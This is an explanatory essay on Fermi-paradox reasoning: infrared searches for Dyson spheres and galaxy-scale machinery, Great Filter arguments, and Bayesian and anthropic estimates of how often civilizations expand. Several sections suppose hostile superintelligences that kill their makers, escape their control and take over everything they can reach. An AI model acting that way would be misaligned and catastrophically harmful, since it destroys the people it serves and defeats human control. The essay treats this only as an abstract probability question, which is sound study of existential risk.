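Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used JWST to examine two Dyson sphere candidates without known radio emission. In both cases, the infrared came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. One galaxy's light had travelled for more than seven billion years and the other's for more than four billion. A Dyson sphere of the right temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so JWST could not have shown it as a separate object. At the wavelengths where they could measure each star separately from the galaxy, neither star had a significant infrared excess.

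The evidence against the other five is less direct. Ren and colleagues found that in most of the original seven, the infrared source is slightly displaced from the star, as it would be if the infrared came from a background galaxy. A companion study of ten candidate stars, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), notes that waste heat does well on six of nine criteria for a good sign of technology, but is ambiguous. Even if all seven candidates had been real, they would have made up one in 700,000 of the stars searched.

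The searches differ in the aftermaths they could have revealed:

| Aftermath | Relevant searches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm machines using most of a galaxy's starlight | Annis; Griffith and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Curtis and colleagues | Dusty galaxies look similar |
| Very cold machines enclosing a whole galaxy | Lacki | The enclosure must be complete |
| Warm machines using 5–25% of a galaxy's starlight | Curtis and colleagues | Only 129 galaxies |
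| Machines using part of one star's light | Suazo and colleagues | Only stars within 1,000 light-years |
| One enclosed star in another galaxy | None | Too faint |
| A dead planet | None | No large energy use |

An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war belongs in the last row, and only studies of a planet's air or surface could reveal one. Searches of nearby stars might have found Bostrom's solar-system-sized calculating device, provided it let some of its star's light escape. An expansion across many galaxies would have been easiest to find, but only if it had reached the galaxies astronomers examined.

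### How much of the past light cone the searches cover

Ćirković wrote in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) that nobody had found a galaxy-scale civilization "in spite of the huge volume of space surveyed". But that volume is small compared with our past light cone. Of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues examined, 84% lie within about 390 million light-years. A sphere of that radius has a volume of 0.25 cubic billion light-years. Olson and Ord calculated a total of 1,268 for s, their measure of the opportunities for a visible expansion to begin. Even if expansions had been starting in the sphere at the peak rate ever since the Big Bang, it would contribute only about 3.4 to that total, or less than 0.3%.

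A search can do better than this, because an expansion may begin far beyond the surveyed galaxies and spread into them later. Suppose it began t years ago at distance r and moves at a fraction v of the speed of light. Ignoring the growth of the universe, it has not reached us yet if r is greater than vt. When the light that we now see left a galaxy at distance D, the front had been moving for t − D years. A survey that extends to distance D can therefore show the edge of the domain only if

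r < vt + (1 − v)D

Light from the beginning of the expansion has reached us if r is less than t. If expansions can begin anywhere with equal probability, the share of visible domains that extend into the surveyed region is

[(vt + (1 − v)D)³ − (vt)³] / [t³ − (vt)³]

For expansions that began six billion years ago, this gives:

| Speed v | Survey to 390 million light-years | Survey to 2.3 billion light-years |
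|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 36% |

The percentages rise with speed because fast domains that haven't reached us must be close to doing so. But there are fewer such domains, as the factor 1 − v³ showed earlier. The table also uses assumptions that favor the searches, namely that astronomers examined every galaxy out to the stated distance and that each galaxy changed as soon as the front arrived. The last column matches the reach of Lacki's search, so it applies only if the expanders enclose whole galaxies and keep their machinery extremely cold.

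### The detectable fraction

Inference from an empty sky depends on the share of all expanding domains on our past light cone that existing data would have revealed, which Olson and Ord call *frac*. They point out that people have looked at the sky and seen no expanding civilizations, but they leave the value of *frac* open.

The infrared searches suggest that frac is low. If expanders move at half the speed of light and use most of the starlight they reach, the table allows a frac of about 3% for expansions of that age. At the earlier example appearance rate of 0.001, there would be 1.11 visible domains on average. The searches would be expected to find 0.03 of them, so they would find nothing about 97% of the time. If the expanders used only 1% of the starlight, frac would be close to zero at any speed.

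Other astronomical data might raise the estimate considerably. Astronomers have photographed galaxies billions of light-years away for many other purposes, and they might have noticed if a large part of the sky had lost most of its visible galaxies. In one of Olson's scenarios, slow domains cover 11% of the sky, and it would be surprising if everybody had overlooked such a loss over that large an area. A subtler change, or a domain that covered a small patch of sky, could easily have been missed. So frac may be close to one for slow expanders that make galaxies go dark, and close to zero for those that take a little light from each. A single value for all expansions would have to average over these possibilities, and nobody knows how expanders would behave.

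Deeper searches would raise frac most directly. Olson noted in 2020 that searches had reached only as far as nearby galaxies, and that deeper ones might follow. Deeper searches will need instruments sensitive to longer wavelengths, because the expansion of the universe roughly doubles the wavelength of light that travels for about eight billion years. At that distance, the glow of room-temperature machinery arrives at about twenty micrometres instead of ten. Dust and stars in the Milky Way's disc also hide part of the sky, which lowers frac for any survey of distant galaxies.

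Curtis and colleagues want to extend their search to about ten million galaxies with archival measurements. Their current method needs days of computing for each galaxy, but they expect a neural network to take about 0.02 seconds per galaxy, or a little over two days for the whole set. Most of these galaxies, however, have measurements in fewer wavelength bands. When the researchers repeated their tests with only the bands available from wide surveys, they could no longer reliably detect swarms at 4–5% of the starlight, even in elliptical galaxies. They recovered about 40% of swarms at 15% of the starlight and about 90% at 25%. Spectra from SPHEREx, a satellite now mapping the whole sky in the near infrared, could restore some of the lost sensitivity.

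Astronomers could also look for the borders of domains, as Hanson and colleagues suggested. The searches described above examined galaxies one at a time, so dust could easily explain a small excess in any one of them. But dust would be unlikely to brighten thousands of neighbouring galaxies by the same few percent, with the effect stopping at a spherical boundary. Astronomers could look for that pattern in a survey with accurate distances, even if the excess were too small to be convincing in any single galaxy.

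Detecting swarms colder than about −120 °C would take a different telescope, such as PRIMA, a proposed space observatory that would measure wavelengths from 24 to 261 micrometres. PRIMA would also measure ordinary cold dust, the main source of confusion. Curtis and colleagues simulated such measurements for M77 and found that they would not be enough to tell swarms from dust, but would show where the predictions of the two explanations differ most, at around ten micrometres. JWST could then test that prediction. Better telescopes would not reveal machines that spread from galaxy to galaxy and leave nearly all the starlight alone, so if some expansions are like that, frac will stay below one.

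## What an empty sky says about each kind of catastrophe

If astronomers examined every galaxy in our past light cone and found no expansion anywhere, they could conclude that few civilizations, if any, had ended in loud catastrophes. But they could not tell whether such catastrophes are unusual or whether hardly any civilizations have existed. The first explanation would be reassuring, at least about AI that expands, but the second would give us no reason to think we are safer.

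### From the Great Filter to hostile AI

When Hanson proposed the Great Filter in 1998, he presented it as a conflict between experts. Biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists have standard accounts of how dead matter could become a civilization that fills space. Together, these accounts imply a much smaller filter than the one we observe, so at least one must be wrong. The hard part is behind us if the biologists are wrong about how easily life and intelligence evolve, but it may still be ahead if the social scientists are wrong about where technology leads.

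In *Where are they?* (2008), Bostrom wrote, "I hope that our Mars probes discover nothing" (quoted in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, 2020). He reasoned that if life had started separately on two planets of one solar system, it would probably be common, and the origin of life could no longer be the filter.

Bostrom also asked which dangers could stop nearly every civilization. He thought asteroids and supervolcanoes were poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A technology that every advanced civilization eventually discovers seemed more likely, and he included AI on his list. A hostile superintelligence might well kill its makers reliably enough to be a late filter, but a late filter must also leave the sky empty, and a superintelligence that expanded through space would be likely to fill it with visible activity.

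Katja Grace made this objection in November 2010, in a blog post called *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. The "explosions" are superintelligences that take over everything they can reach. *SIA says AI is no big threat* explains that if humanity produced such a machine, we would have to be roughly the first in our past light cone to get through the whole Great Filter, because anyone earlier would already have transformed this part of the universe.

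Hanson credited Grace with the point in *Beware Future Filters*, a post from the same month. He reckoned that none of the more than 10²⁰ old stars we can see has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the filter must reduce a star's chance of producing one by at least twenty powers of ten. If even a tenth of those powers of ten lie ahead of us, our chance of starting a visible expansion is below 1%.

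He then ruled out several dangers as late filters. A powerful hostile AI would have left a visible mark ("we'd see the paperclips out there"), and so would a fast-spreading swarm of replicators. He also ruled out a mere change in values, because a civilization's descendants could still expand. That left slow replicators, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ended growth, and unfriendly aliens. All of these except the aliens would be silent catastrophes.

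The shorter list puzzled Hanson, because none of the remaining dangers seemed likely to stop nearly every civilization. Judging by past wars and epidemics, he thought such events could conceivably kill half of humanity but would very rarely kill all of it. Even if they did, intelligence might evolve again in other primates or mammals. He concluded that either the whole filter is behind us or some danger, on the list or not, is far worse than it looks. He considered the first more likely and suggested the origin of life as the hard step.

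In *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012, Lewis also argued that belief in a late filter counts against belief in a high risk from hostile AI, and vice versa. The more confident we are that many civilizations reach our stage and then fail, the less we should expect expanding AI to be what stops them. If we are confident that hostile AI is the main danger to civilizations like ours, we should conclude that very few such civilizations have existed.

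### The argument in steps

Put together, these posts make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If the filter is late, many civilizations in our past light cone have reached the human stage.
2. If hostile superintelligence is what usually stops them, many hostile superintelligences have existed there.
3. Hostile superintelligences usually expand, and their expansion changes the look of the galaxies they reach.
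4. We should therefore see some of these expansions, or one of them should already have taken over the Solar System.
5. We see no expansion, and nobody has taken over the Solar System.
6. So either the filter is not late, or something else usually stops civilizations.

The argument doesn't apply to silent catastrophes, so a late filter could consist entirely of engineered pandemics.

Even for hostile AI, the conclusion is about the fate of other civilizations, not the danger to ours. Lewis gave an example in which a planet has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would then be empty, but AI would still be extremely dangerous to us. A commenter on the LessWrong version made the same point by suggesting that the title should instead say unfriendly AI can't be the *only* great filter.

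Commenters in the thread argued most over whether we should expect to see anything. One objected that we would hardly ever see machines expanding at nearly the speed of light before they reached us, however common they were. Another replied that fast expansion also uses up the places where new civilizations could arise. If expanders were common, most civilizations that see an empty sky would have appeared much earlier than we did.

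This answer supports the fourth step, which covers expansions that would have reached us as well as those we would see. But it counts the fact that nobody has taken over the Solar System as evidence, even though we wouldn't be here to notice if someone had. Whether that is legitimate depends on how we should reason from our own existence. The thread also discussed limited goals and hiding, either of which would make some takeovers silent and so weaken the third step.

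Several commenters doubted that anyone had ever used hostile AI to explain the empty sky. One who identified with the Singularity Institute, then the best-known organization working on the dangers of AI, said that people there had always thought such AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. Others found the idea in lists of proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox. Garrett has since defended it more seriously, though his version works only if AI destroys civilizations without leaving a machine that expands.

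### Four possible universes

The argument depends on what "many" means. Let M now be the expected number of human-stage civilizations in our past light cone (in the earlier calculation, M counted only takeovers). Let q be the probability that a human-stage civilization ends in visible expansion of any kind, good or bad. If civilizations expand independently of one another, the average number of expansions is Mq, and

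Probability of an empty sky = exp(−Mq)

Here "empty" means that a perfect survey would find no expansion and that none has reached us.

The formula quantifies Lewis's two opposed beliefs. An empty sky has at least a 5% chance only if Mq is about three or less. If hostile machines end half of all human-stage civilizations and then expand, M must be about six or less to meet that condition.

Since we don't know M, the same observation can be explained by a small M or a small q. Suppose M is either 0.001 or 1,000, q is either 0.5 or 0.001, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. After we learn that the sky is empty, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each combination by its chance of producing an empty sky, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

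| M | q | Chance of an empty sky | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 99.95% | 25% | 42.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Almost 100% | 25% | 42.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | About 10⁻²¹⁷ | 25% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 37% | 25% | 15.5% |

The empty sky practically rules out a universe with many civilizations that usually expand. But the probability that q is 0.5 falls only from 50% to about 42%, because a universe with hardly any civilizations explains the empty sky just as well. The empty sky is mostly evidence about M, since the probability that there have been about a thousand civilizations falls from 50% to less than 16%.

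Nor does it help much to change the larger value of M:

| Larger value of M | Probability that q = 0.5, after an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

The probability can't fall below about a third, because an empty sky can at most rule out one of the four universes without counting against the other three. If M were 10,000, even the lower value of q would produce about ten expansions, so an empty sky would count against both universes with many civilizations. We would learn that M is small, but nothing new about q.

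A less thorough survey can therefore lower our estimate of q more than a perfect one. If expansion is slow and existing data would reveal only 3% of it, the thousand civilizations in the first table count as only 30. The probability that q is 0.5 then falls to 34% instead of 42%, because an empty sky would then be unsurprising if q is 0.001. With a much worse survey, that probability would hardly change.

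The inference would be far stronger if we knew that M was large. With M at 1,000, an empty sky would make a q of 0.5 unbelievable. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes this stronger inference by assuming that we are not unique. It argues that some limit must then lie ahead of civilizations like ours, so we have good reasons to worry about the Great Filter and none to worry about the usual AI scenario, in which machines consume everything. But the empty sky is also a reason to doubt the assumption that we are not unique.

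### How uncertain M is

An M of 0.001 is worth taking seriously despite the number of planets. The blog post *SSC Journal Club* uses a coin toss to explain why. Suppose God makes ten billion alien civilizations if the coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average number is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) criticizes the usual way of using the Drake equation, in which people choose one value for each factor and multiply them as if they were certain of all of them. In the paper's toy example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value of 0.1 gives a galaxy of 100 billion stars an average of 100 civilizations, and a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of having none. Drawing each factor at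 random from its range instead leaves 21% of galaxies empty.

Sandberg and colleagues considered the origin of life the most uncertain part of the Drake equation. Nobody knows what chemical accident was needed, how much suitable material a young planet contains, or how long it remains suitable. They described the number of times life starts on a habitable planet with a distribution whose median is one and whose standard deviation is fifty powers of ten. The median is a generous estimate, but the wide spread allows for a universe in which life almost never begins. The resulting number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

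They then updated these estimates with four kinds of evidence, each taken separately:

| Evidence | Probability that we are alone in the Galaxy | Probability that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-scale civilization in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
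| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The two strongest results depend on assumptions about what civilizations do. The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-scale civilizations are possible and, if they are, a 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one. The last row uses a formula that assumes detectable civilizations go on to settle the Galaxy permanently. If most of them ended in silent catastrophes instead, the lack of settlers would be much weaker evidence that we are alone. So the 85% can't be used to rule out silent catastrophes, because the model already assumes that they seldom prevent settlement.

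Sandberg and colleagues also looked at which estimates the evidence changed most. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median share of planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilization fell by at most a factor of about two. They concluded that the filter is probably behind us and that the empty sky is no reason for pessimism about human survival.

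That conclusion largely follows from where they placed the uncertainty. They let the lifetime vary over eight powers of ten and the origin of life over about two hundred, so most of the change was in the estimate for the origin of life. They say the result would not hold if the early steps were uncertain by less than seven powers of ten, or if the share of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain.

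A commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that we should be much less surprised if fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ evolved intelligent life than if fewer than one civilization in 10¹⁰⁰ avoided destroying itself. The origin of life may require many molecules to come together by chance in exactly the right way. Civilizations differ and can see some dangers coming, so a few should survive even a terrible danger. Sandberg and colleagues note that the silence would still be largely unexplained if only 99% of civilizations annihilated themselves. When M is a million, a silent catastrophe would have to stop all but about three civilizations in a million to explain the silence, unless other civilizations chose to stay at home.

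### How much depends on the prior

Verendel and Häggström had already studied the same problem with Hanson's filter in place of the Drake equation. In Verendel and Häggström (2015), *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, the expected number of civilizations visible throughout the observable universe is

N × r × s × q

where N is the number of planets that could support life, perhaps 10²². The probability that such a planet develops life as simple as an amoeba is r, and the probability that simple life leads to a human-stage civilization is s. The last factor, q, is again the chance that a human-stage civilization goes on to become visible.

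Verendel and Häggström wanted to test Bostrom's claim that finding extraterrestrial life would be bad news. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each combination of r, s and q seems before the evidence. They tried three priors. In the first, each factor is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. They pointed out that under this prior, the probability that r is below 10⁻⁵⁰ is only 10⁻⁵⁰, so anyone using it hardly takes that possibility seriously.

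The second prior is log-uniform, meaning that each power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 is equally likely. The third is also log-uniform but makes r, s and q identical. This is an extreme version of the plausible idea that complexity may be generally easy or generally hard to develop in a given universe, so that if one step is easy, the others probably are too.

Verendel and Häggström presented their results as graphs. For N = 10²², their formulas give these expected values of q:

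| Prior | Before any evidence | After an empty sky | After also finding primitive life | After also finding a human-stage civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 50% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| Identical, log-uniform | 0.43% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last two columns assume that the new discovery is on one planet and the rest of the sky is still empty. With either of the independent priors, finding life lowers q, as Hanson and Bostrom expected. If r and s are larger than we feared, q must be smaller for the sky to be empty. With identical factors, finding life raises q about a hundredfold, because evidence that one step is easier is also evidence that the others are.

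The effect of the empty sky alone varies just as much. With the independent log-uniform prior, it hardly lowers the estimate of q, because there was already a good chance that r or s was tiny. If the prior makes all three factors identical, it lowers the estimate by a factor of about 20 million, because if one factor is small, they all are. Someone who started from that prior would conclude that almost no human-stage civilizations become visible.

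Verendel and Häggström thought the third prior too extreme to be a very good choice, but showed that a prior which gives some probability to every region of possible values can produce the same reversal. Sandberg and colleagues considered two physical causes of correlation, life travelling between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize many planets at once, and found that they made only a modest difference. But these causes link one planet with another, and give no reason to think that a universe where life starts easily is also one where civilizations survive.

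None of these calculations uses the fact that life evolved on Earth. Verendel and Häggström left it out because all observers would find that life evolved on their own planet, but they acknowledged that leaving it out is disputed. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, worked through several rules for including it. Verendel and Häggström also called every conclusion in this area highly tentative. Scientists usually have either independent evidence for a prior or enough data to make the choice of prior unimportant, and here we have neither.

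Hanson (2021) states his view in his title, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*. Finding a planet with ruined cities would be worse news than finding an amoeba, because it would be strong evidence that civilizations reach our stage and that at least one of them failed afterwards. Our estimate of M would rise, and if the rest of the sky stayed empty, our estimate of q would have to fall. We would therefore learn more about our own prospects from one silent catastrophe nearby, if we could detect it, than from any number of undetectable ones.

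### Good expansion and loud catastrophe

Verendel and Häggström treated q as a rough guide to humanity's prospects. But q also includes machines that killed their makers, and those would be just as visible. Let a be the probability that a human-stage civilization ends in good expansion, and b the probability that it ends in a loud catastrophe that expands. Then q = a + b, and

Probability of an empty sky = exp(−M(a + b))

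*SIA says AI is no big threat* comes close to this when it says the filter makes us less likely to colonize space peacefully and also less likely to "horribly colonize it". Neither that post nor the other works discussed here seem to separate the two terms, though deriving the consequences takes only a little algebra.

Since a and b appear only as a sum, we can't infer their ratio from an empty sky. Suppose M is 1,000. If a is 0.0009 and b is 0.0001, nine out of ten expansions are good, and the chance of an empty sky is 37%. If we swap the two values, nine out of ten expansions are catastrophes, and the chance is still 37%. Seeing an empty sky therefore shouldn't change the relative odds we give these two possibilities.

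The same holds for any M and q. Let h = b/(a + b) be the share of expansions that are catastrophes. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | M, q, empty sky) = P(h | M, q)

because the chance of an empty sky depends on M and q but not on h. If our opinion about h doesn't depend on M or q in the first place, the sky leaves it completely unchanged.

In the four universes described earlier, the average value of q falls from 25% to 21% once we know that the sky is empty. If four out of five expansions are catastrophes, the possible endings for a human-stage civilization change as follows:

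| Outcome | Before | After an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Loud catastrophe that expands | 20% | 17% |
| Good expansion | 5% | 4% |
| No visible expansion | 75% | 79% |

An empty sky makes a loud takeover and a good future among the stars slightly less likely, in the same proportion. If a civilization like ours expands at all, the chance that its makers have lost control is 80% both before and after we account for the empty sky. The silence is therefore no evidence that superintelligence is safe. The probability lost from the first two rows goes to the last one, which includes pandemics, nuclear wars, superintelligences that can't be seen from space, and civilizations that live happily at home. We can't learn from the sky how the 79% is divided among them.

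The ratio could change if h and q were connected. Perhaps hostile machines nearly always expand, while civilizations that keep control of their machines usually stay at home. Control would then usually fail in a universe with frequent expansion, and an empty sky would be slight evidence against being in such a universe. Suppose 90% of expansions are catastrophes when q is 0.5, but only 10% when q is 0.001. The average ratio of loud catastrophes to good expansions in the four universes then falls only slightly, from 8.84 to 8.79. The connection could also run the other way, if civilizations that kept control expanded and hostile machines usually broke down.

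Finding an expansion would be strong evidence that q is not tiny, but it would not settle the matter either, because a and b would both rise.

### Two dangers that exclude each other

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) starts from Lewis's opposition between a late filter and hostile AI. Miller describes the two dangers as anti-correlated and builds Bayesian models in which humanity faces at most one of them but might get evidence of both. Miller concludes that we should possibly be more optimistic about our long-term survival if we had convincing evidence for both dangers than if we had it for only one.

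A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 25% chance that we face a late filter, a 25% chance that we face hostile AI, and a 50% chance that we face neither. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that our methods for recognizing these dangers are perfect, and a 10% chance that they are flawed and always indicate both. If they indicate only the filter, they must be perfect, so the filter is real. If they indicate both dangers, they must be flawed, because both can't be real. Their results are then no evidence of either danger, so the chance that we face neither goes back to 50%.

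The result depends on both warnings having the same fault. If the evidence for each danger is independent, a second warning makes our situation look worse. Suppose each piece of evidence is twenty times as likely if its danger is real as if it isn't. Evidence for the filter alone then lowers the chance that we face neither danger from 50% to about 9%, and evidence for both lowers it to about 5%. One warning comes mainly from astronomy and biology and the other from computer science, so a shared mistake is possible but not the obvious explanation.

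Superintelligence and a late filter also rule each other out only if the AI is loud, meaning visible from space. A superintelligence that killed its makers and stayed invisible would itself be part of a late filter, so convincing evidence for both dangers might be evidence of a single one.

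## How our own existence changes the estimate

The last section's example used the empty sky to compare four possible universes, two with about a thousand human-stage civilizations each and two with almost none, but it left out the fact that we exist. A civilization like ours is more likely to arise in a given region of a crowded universe than in the same region of a nearly barren one, but philosophers disagree about whether that should count in favour of the crowded universe. If it should, our existence lowers the estimate of q far more than the empty sky does alone.

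### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) is the rule that one should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation they contain. In *SIA doomsday: The filter is ahead* (2010), Katja Grace explains it with a coin toss that creates one person on tails and two on heads. Under SIA, someone who knows only this setup and that they exist should think heads twice as likely as tails. Grace adds that many people think the odds should stay even.

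The main rival to SIA is the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), under which we reason as if we were picked at random from a group of observers who really exist, known as the reference class. SSA favours hypotheses on which people like us make up a large share of that class, however many of us there are. Grace illustrates it in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* with people who wear silly hats, and we can add hats to the coin toss to compare the two rules. Suppose tails creates one person, who wears a silly hat, and heads creates ten people, two of whom wear one. You find a silly hat on your head. Under SSA, tails is five times as likely as heads, because everyone wears a hat if the coin lands tails and only a fifth of people do if it lands heads. Under SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails, because heads creates two people with hats and tails creates one.

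### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

Grace applied SIA to three imaginary worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development, of which ours is the middle one. In every world, one planet gets through all three stages and colonizes space. The other two planets stop before life begins in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and just after our own stage in the third. The first two worlds therefore each have one planet at our stage, and the third has three. If the worlds seemed equally likely at first, SIA raises the probability of the third, where the filter is late, from one third to three fifths. With a realistic number of planets, the third world would have an enormous number at our stage, and a late filter would be almost certain.

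Hanson accepted this argument in *Very Bad News*, writing that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve humanity's refuges. The argument was awkward for him because he had favoured SIA partly as a defence against the older doomsday argument.

The doomsday argument starts from the fact that roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. That is half of everyone who will ever live if the total reaches 200 billion, but only one in 2,000 if it reaches 200 trillion. SSA therefore raises the odds of the short future over the long one by a factor of a thousand. SIA cancels this, since each future contains exactly one person with your place in the order of births. But it can't cancel Grace's argument, because a universe with a late filter contains many more civilizations in our situation.

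SSA doesn't reliably avoid a higher estimate of extinction risk either. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reprints the abstract of Grace's thesis, which applied three popular principles, at most one of which can be correct, to the Great Filter. All three imply that extinction is a greater risk than we would otherwise think, though SSA gives different results for some parameter values.

To apply SIA to the four universes, we multiply each probability by M, the expected number of human-stage civilizations, and rescale:

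| M | q | Probability after an empty sky | Probability after applying SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 42.2% | 0.0003% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 42.2% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 15.5% | 99.9995% |

The probability that q is 0.5 drops from 42% to about three in a million. This is because the self-indication assumption (SIA) practically rules out universes with few civilizations, the only ones in which a high q is compatible with an empty sky.

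The example exaggerates the drop because it allows only two values of M. If M were 2, a q of 0.5 would still leave a 37% chance of an empty sky, but the example does not include that value of M.

Armstrong at first endorsed Grace's argument but later criticized it in *SIA won't doom you*, objecting that her diagram has no dates. A civilization that arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, whereas one that arose after a trillion years and saw nobody would have overwhelming evidence for one. We are in neither situation, so SIA implies only that many civilizations exist at about our level at about our time. If life everywhere needs the same several billion years to reach that level, they might all have reached it together, and there need not be a filter.

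Armstrong conceded that such a coincidence is very improbable, and Grace replied that if a filter stopped earlier civilizations, it has probably not just moved. Armstrong expected a full analysis to show that SIA raises the risk slightly. In *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, another critic withdrew an objection entirely after deciding that it framed the problem badly.

### Olson and Ord's calculation

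*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) includes the dates in its calculation. The calculation uses γ, the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear, measured in the same units as α, the rate for expansions. Since a share q of human-stage civilizations expand, α = γq.

The first step is to choose a prior for γ. This rate is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten, so the paper uses a log-uniform prior, P(γ) ∝ 1/γ, which gives each power of ten the same weight.

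Next comes SIA. It might seem to require a count of every observer who will ever live, including those in vast civilizations of the distant future, and Olson and Ord thought it probably hopeless to estimate that number. Fortunately it cancels out as soon as we take account of what we know about ourselves. We belong to a human-stage civilization that appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that no expander has taken over. The number of such civilizations in a given volume is proportional to

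γ × exp(−γqv³s)

which is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the share of space that is still free. (The second factor is the formula given earlier for unoccupied space, with γq in place of α.)

Multiplying this by the prior removes the γ in front and leaves exp(−γqv³s). The last step is to add up the results for all values of γ, which gives 1/(qv³s). Since s is the same whatever q and v are, it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled, and what remains is

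P(q) becomes P(q)/q

P(v) becomes P(v)/v³

SIA favours higher values of γ up to the point where expanders would leave hardly any space for civilizations like ours to arise. If expansion is rare (low q) or slow (low v), γ can rise further before that happens, so the universe can hold more civilizations in our position. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* describes a similar rule of thumb, in which SIA favours roughly the largest rate that doesn't make the empty sky too unlikely.

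The result requires a wide enough prior on γ. If v is at least 0.1 and q is at least one in 10,000, the prior has to stretch from well below 0.001 to well above 10,000 civilizations per cubic billion light-years per billion years. Olson and Ord consider both ends unremarkable. Anyone already certain that q or v is practically zero would learn nothing, because expanders would then never use up enough space to matter.

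If q is either 0.5 or 0.001, and both are equally likely at first, the new weights are 2 and 1,000, so the probability that q is 0.5 falls to 0.2%. That is still a drastic change, though much less extreme than three in a million, because there are now universes with intermediate numbers of civilizations. For someone who initially thought every value between 0.001 and 1 equally likely, the median for q would fall from about 50% to about 3%.

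The effect on speed can be even stronger. Olson and Ord imagine that two equally convincing lectures leave you thinking the practical speed limit for expansion is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light. SIA favors the slow universe by the cube of the ratio between the speeds, which makes it 9³ = 729 times as likely as the fast one (they round this to about 1,000). You should then be 99.9% sure of the lower speed.

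They regard this as a prediction that engineers could test. Breakthrough Starshot is a project to send tiny probes to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light, and if SIA is right, we should expect it to run into unforeseen difficulties. If much faster travel begins to look practical instead, the prediction of a low q loses credibility too, because both predictions come from the same reasoning. But Starshot's success would not settle how fast an expansion can go, because a probe that flies past the nearest star doesn't have to brake, copy itself or survive the dust between galaxies. And if the prediction fails, the model of expansion could be wrong rather than SIA.

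### What a search can change

Before any search, SIA makes it quite likely that expansions are visible. Olson showed in 2020 that if the expansion speed v is known, as a fraction of the speed of light, we should expect to see 1/v³ − 1 domains on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − v³. At a tenth of the speed of light, the average is 999 and the chance of seeing none is 0.1%. At nine-tenths, the average is 0.37 and the chance of seeing none is 73%.

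A perfect survey that found nothing would therefore be a great surprise if expansion is slow and no surprise if it is fast. In fact the chance of finding none is v³, which exactly cancels the 1/v³ that SIA had introduced. For a survey that would detect only a share *frac* of the visible domains, the weight on each speed becomes

P(v) / [v³ + frac(1 − v³)]

For the two lectures, this gives:

| frac | Odds of 0.1 against 0.9, after finding none | Probability that v is 0.1 |
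|---|---|---|
| 0 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 67 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Existing infrared surveys are near the top of this table. Their reach depends on the speed of expansion. For expansions six billion years old, the earlier estimates were 0.3% at a tenth of the speed of light and 6% at nine-tenths, which lower the odds only to about 190 to 1. But if slow expanders make whole galaxies go dark, *frac* may be close to one for them, and most of SIA's weighting toward low speeds is already gone.

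The same survey does not change the estimate of q. SIA fixes the rate of expansions, α, at a value that depends on v but not on q, because a higher γ offsets a lower q. Every value of q then predicts the same number of visible expansions, so the count is not evidence about q, even if it isn't zero. In the four universes, by contrast, finding at least one expansion would have raised the probability that q is 0.5 from 50% to about 61%, because M could not rise above 1,000 to make up for a low q.

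To learn about q, we would have to find out how many civilizations reach the human stage or what happens to them afterwards. A search that could detect human-stage civilizations, living or dead, would measure γ more directly, and finding none would raise the estimate of q. But the Galaxy is such a small part of our past light cone that even a complete census of it would be evidence only against extremely small values of q.

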